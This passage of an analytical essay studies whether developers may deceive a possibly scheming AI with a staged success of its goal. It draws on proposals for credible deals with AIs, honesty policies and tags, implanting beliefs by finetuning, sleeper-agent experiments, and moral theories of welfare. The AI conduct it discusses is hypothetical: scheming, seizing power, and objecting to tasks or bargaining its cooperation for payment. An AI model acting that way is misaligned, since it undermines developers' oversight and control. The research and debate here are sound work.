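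The fourth premise assumes that only this AI's behaviour matters. Later AIs may find out what happened, and so may the same AI. One reader first described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which cheating is always better in a single round but cooperation can last if the rounds keep coming. The reader then withdrew the label, because an AI does gain by trusting a genuine offer, but kept the point about repetition. Suppose that cheating on one deal saves the developers 5 units, and that each further deal would be worth 2 units to them but requires trust. If there is always a 90% chance of another deal, they can expect

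0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9

more deals, worth 18 units, and cheating is a bad idea. If the chance is 50%, they can expect only one more, worth 2, and cheating pays.

The same reader worries that the early deals will be small and that the relationship may end soon after the stakes become large. Developers could then keep dozens of small promises and still have good reason to break the large one. The calculation also assumes that somebody finds out, since a fake that nobody discovers does no damage to trust. But a company planning to use one repeatedly would need everyone who worked on it to keep quiet.

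### Making promises believable

Developers who want to pay honestly still have to convince the AI that they will, and some proposals try to reduce how much it has to trust them. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests donating the payment to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, so that the AI mainly has to trust the foundation. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* would have the company sign contracts with several people whom the AI chooses, because they can sue the company for breaking its word and an AI can't. Each of them publicly recommends that AIs work for the company, and the company pays them if the AI kept its side of the bargain. They promise the AI to spend the money as it asks.

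Neither scheme solves the problem that Potham describes, since the AI still has to believe that the foundation or the contracts exist. The person who proposed the contracts admits having no clever solution, and expects most of the credibility to come from particular people's habit of keeping promises, which appears throughout the training data in ways that are hard to fake. Other participants in the discussion oppose bargaining with AIs at all. One fears that the payments would go to whichever models were best at manipulating people.

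Researchers have already kept a few promises to AIs. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do instead of deceiving them, and offered to donate to causes it chose if it objected. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But offering money had no more effect than offering to take Claude's objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can keep promises to an AI than that payment motivates one.

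Deception in one place can undo this. *Making deals with early schemers* lists teaching AIs synthetic facts among the things that could harm human credibility, if the AIs know about it. Finetuning an AI to believe in a red car is a clear example of such teaching. Even if that AI never found out, a later one might read about the method and wonder which of its beliefs came from a universe context.

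### Honesty policies

Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, by Lukas Finnveden, proposes that AI companies decide in advance when they will be honest with AIs. Its first rule is that companies shouldn't deceive AIs about deals. They would list the situations where it would be most valuable for an AI to believe them, such as offering to pay it for evidence of its own misalignment or asking whether it consents to its work. They would not lie in those situations or stage fake versions of them in experiments.

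The second proposal is an honesty string, a fixed piece of text that the company promises to attach only to true statements. The company would teach its models the string and filter it out of everything that ordinary users send. A cryptographic signature is an alternative, but Finnveden knows of no scheme that a language model could check without outside tools, which the company could tamper with.

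The third proposal allows lies but promises compensation for the harm they do. If an AI helps people in a way that harms its own interests, the company will later try to compensate it enough that it doesn't regret helping. An AI that believed this promise could act as though people were telling it the truth. The company would save the model's weights, and ideally its prompts, so that investigators with much better tools could one day work out what it was owed. Finnveden accepts that compensation would need a maximum, since no company could repay an AI for giving up an 80% chance of taking over the world. The promise also wouldn't work on myopic AIs that care only about the next year, which are otherwise the easiest to pacify.

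Finnveden would still allow a good deal of deception. Developers could train models on false instructions for making weapons, mislead them about security measures, and present them with fake opportunities to seize power to test whether they take them. In these cases, developers could get most of the benefit without strictly lying, by telling the AI that some of what it has learned about these subjects is false, but not which parts. Experiments that put models in many kinds of odd situations to study their behavior are harder to allow, because an AI that expects them has a reason to doubt everything, including a real offer.

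Finnveden also judges some past experiments by the first rule. One from the "sleeper agents" paper breaks it, because researchers put a model in a situation much like an honest negotiation and didn't follow through even when it confessed. The Claude 3 Opus experiment set a good precedent because the researchers kept their main promises, although the prompt gave Claude false information about how Anthropic trains its models. Finnveden suggests that researchers making future offers should say plainly which of their statements they guarantee.

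Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into a policy that a company, called MAGMA in the draft, could adopt. MAGMA promises not to deceive its AIs with any statement between a pair of honesty tags. The promise has two exceptions. Text from the internet may contain the tags next to false statements, and testers may put lies between the tags when testing a model that has to withstand every possible input, as long as it has been trained not to trust the tags. Only designated administrators can use the tags, and a compliance officer publishes a quarterly report. MAGMA also promises not to remove evidence of its own violations from its training data.

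The draft is more permissive outside the tags. MAGMA must ensure that its models understand the policy. If it creates a version that doesn't understand it, perhaps because that version believes another company made it, MAGMA may not make that version any false offers of cooperation. Compensation is only a stated intention for now, though MAGMA would keep the weights and records needed to pay later.

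Anthropic has made looser commitments to its own models. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) commits the company to telling Claude what it needs to know about its situation and giving appropriate weight to its interests. Anthropic says there that it cares about being honest with Claude but has to balance this against testing Claude in artificial scenarios, and that it hopes to find ways to help Claude trust it "when it counts". Its firmest promise is to preserve the weights of the models it has released for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases such as a legal order to delete them. That would make later compensation possible, but Anthropic hasn't promised any.

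### Staged success under these rules

If developers promise an AI a red car in return for good work and then show it a fake, they break Finnveden's first rule. It is less clear whether they break it if they offer nothing and let the AI discover that somebody has painted the car. That resembles the permitted practice of misleading an AI about its surroundings to make it less dangerous. But an AI whose developers had honestly paid it with a red car would see much the same evidence, so every staged success makes honest payment harder to believe. The purpose of the first rule is therefore a reason not to stage success, even where its wording may not forbid it.

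The compromise Finnveden suggests for other deceptions wouldn't work here. An AI that knows some of its information about the security system is false still has to be careful around the whole system, so uncertainty is enough to hinder its plans. But uncertainty won't make an AI content, because if it knows some of its information about the car is false, it has a reason to go and look at the car.

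Forethought's draft would let MAGMA falsely tell a model that its car is red, provided the model knows the policy and the statement is outside the tags. But the model could ask MAGMA to repeat the statement inside the tags, and a refusal would suggest that it was false. The draft doesn't settle whether the company may implant beliefs by finetuning. Forethought tentatively suggests that it should implant only what it could properly tell a model that doesn't know the policy, because a model may be unable to reason normally about an implanted belief or consider whether the tags were present. Finnveden similarly treats implanting a falsehood like stating one. Neither would let a company get around a ban on lying by finetuning.

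Compensation fits staged success better than the other two proposals do. People could fake the red car during a dangerous period and paint the real car red afterward. If the AI wanted the car to become red once, it would eventually get that. If it wanted the car to be red every day, people would still owe it compensation for the days the car was blue.

### Whether the AI is wronged

Besides getting better behaviour from an AI, honesty may matter for the AI's own sake, if its interests count morally. Anthropic calls Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain" but takes the possibility that Claude has it seriously enough to ask what sort of consent Claude can give to research on it. Deals with an AI don't depend on its moral status. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research told Transformer that an AI only has to act as though it can make deals, but that if AIs were moral patients, people would have a further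 reason to give them some of what they want.

Tomasik adapted the experience machine from Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). It is the standard test of whether a success that never happened can be good for anyone. In the original, neuroscientists offer to float you in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You will seem to write a great novel or make a friend, and while there you won't know that none of it is happening. Nozick thought we would have reasons to refuse. He argued that we want to do certain things, not just experience doing them, and that we want to be a certain kind of person, whereas someone floating in a tank isn't any particular kind of person.

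Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it feels good, so they have to say that the machine could give you an excellent life. They also have to say that an AI pleased about a fake red car is as well off as one pleased about a real one. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that you get what you want, so they think the fake is worth nothing to an AI that wanted a red car, however pleased it is.

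| What happens | If welfare lies in experience | If welfare lies in getting what one wants |
|---|---|---|
| People paint the car and the AI knows | The AI is better off | The AI is better off |
| People paint the car and the AI never finds out | No difference | The AI is better off |
| People stage the success and the AI never finds out | The AI is better off | No difference |
| People stage the success and the AI finds out | Better off until then, perhaps worse afterwards | No difference, unless it also wanted not to be deceived |

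The first column applies only if the AI can feel something. An AI can be content, in the sense of having no further reason to act, without feeling anything. A hedonist would say that nothing people do to such an AI is good or bad for it. Desire theorists disagree about whether the wants of something that feels nothing can count.

Desire theorists also disagree about which wants count. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a serious illness and hoping that the stranger recovers. If the stranger recovers years later without your knowledge, you have got what you wanted, but it is hard to believe that your own life has gone better. Some therefore count only wants about one's own life. An AI's want for a red car in a distant street might be excluded for the same reason. But if the AI has worked for years to get the car painted, the failure of that project is arguably part of its own life,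 and a staged success would hide the failure from it.

The two views lead to much the same answer for an AI with a signal-directed goal, because the red card gives the AI what it wants and also pleases it, if it can be pleased. The moral disagreement arises with world-directed AIs.

An act can also wrong someone without making them worse off, as secretly reading a friend's diary may. Nozick's neuroscientists ask before they connect you, but people who stage a success can't ask the AI without revealing the deception, and an AI that cares about the real car would refuse anyway. Forethought calls it "very morally dubious" to make an AI a peace offering, accept its help and then break the promise. Staging a success without making a promise exploits the AI's trust less, but it still uses the AI's own reasoning to defeat its aim.

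Developers could seek a form of consent from AIs that isn't possible with people. For the deceptions that Finnveden permits, they could tell some copies of the AI what they were doing and let those copies object or negotiate. With staged success, developers would have to keep the copies that knew the car was blue from telling the others. Finnveden acknowledges that a copy with one prompt might not accept being represented by a copy with another.

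The best moral argument for staging success is self-defence. Most people think it is permissible to lie to a murderer about where the victim is hiding, and deceiving a dangerous AI may be kinder than deleting it. But self-defence justifies the lie only if it is necessary. If respraying a real car red would satisfy the AI, and its developers can afford the $2,000, they don't need to lie.
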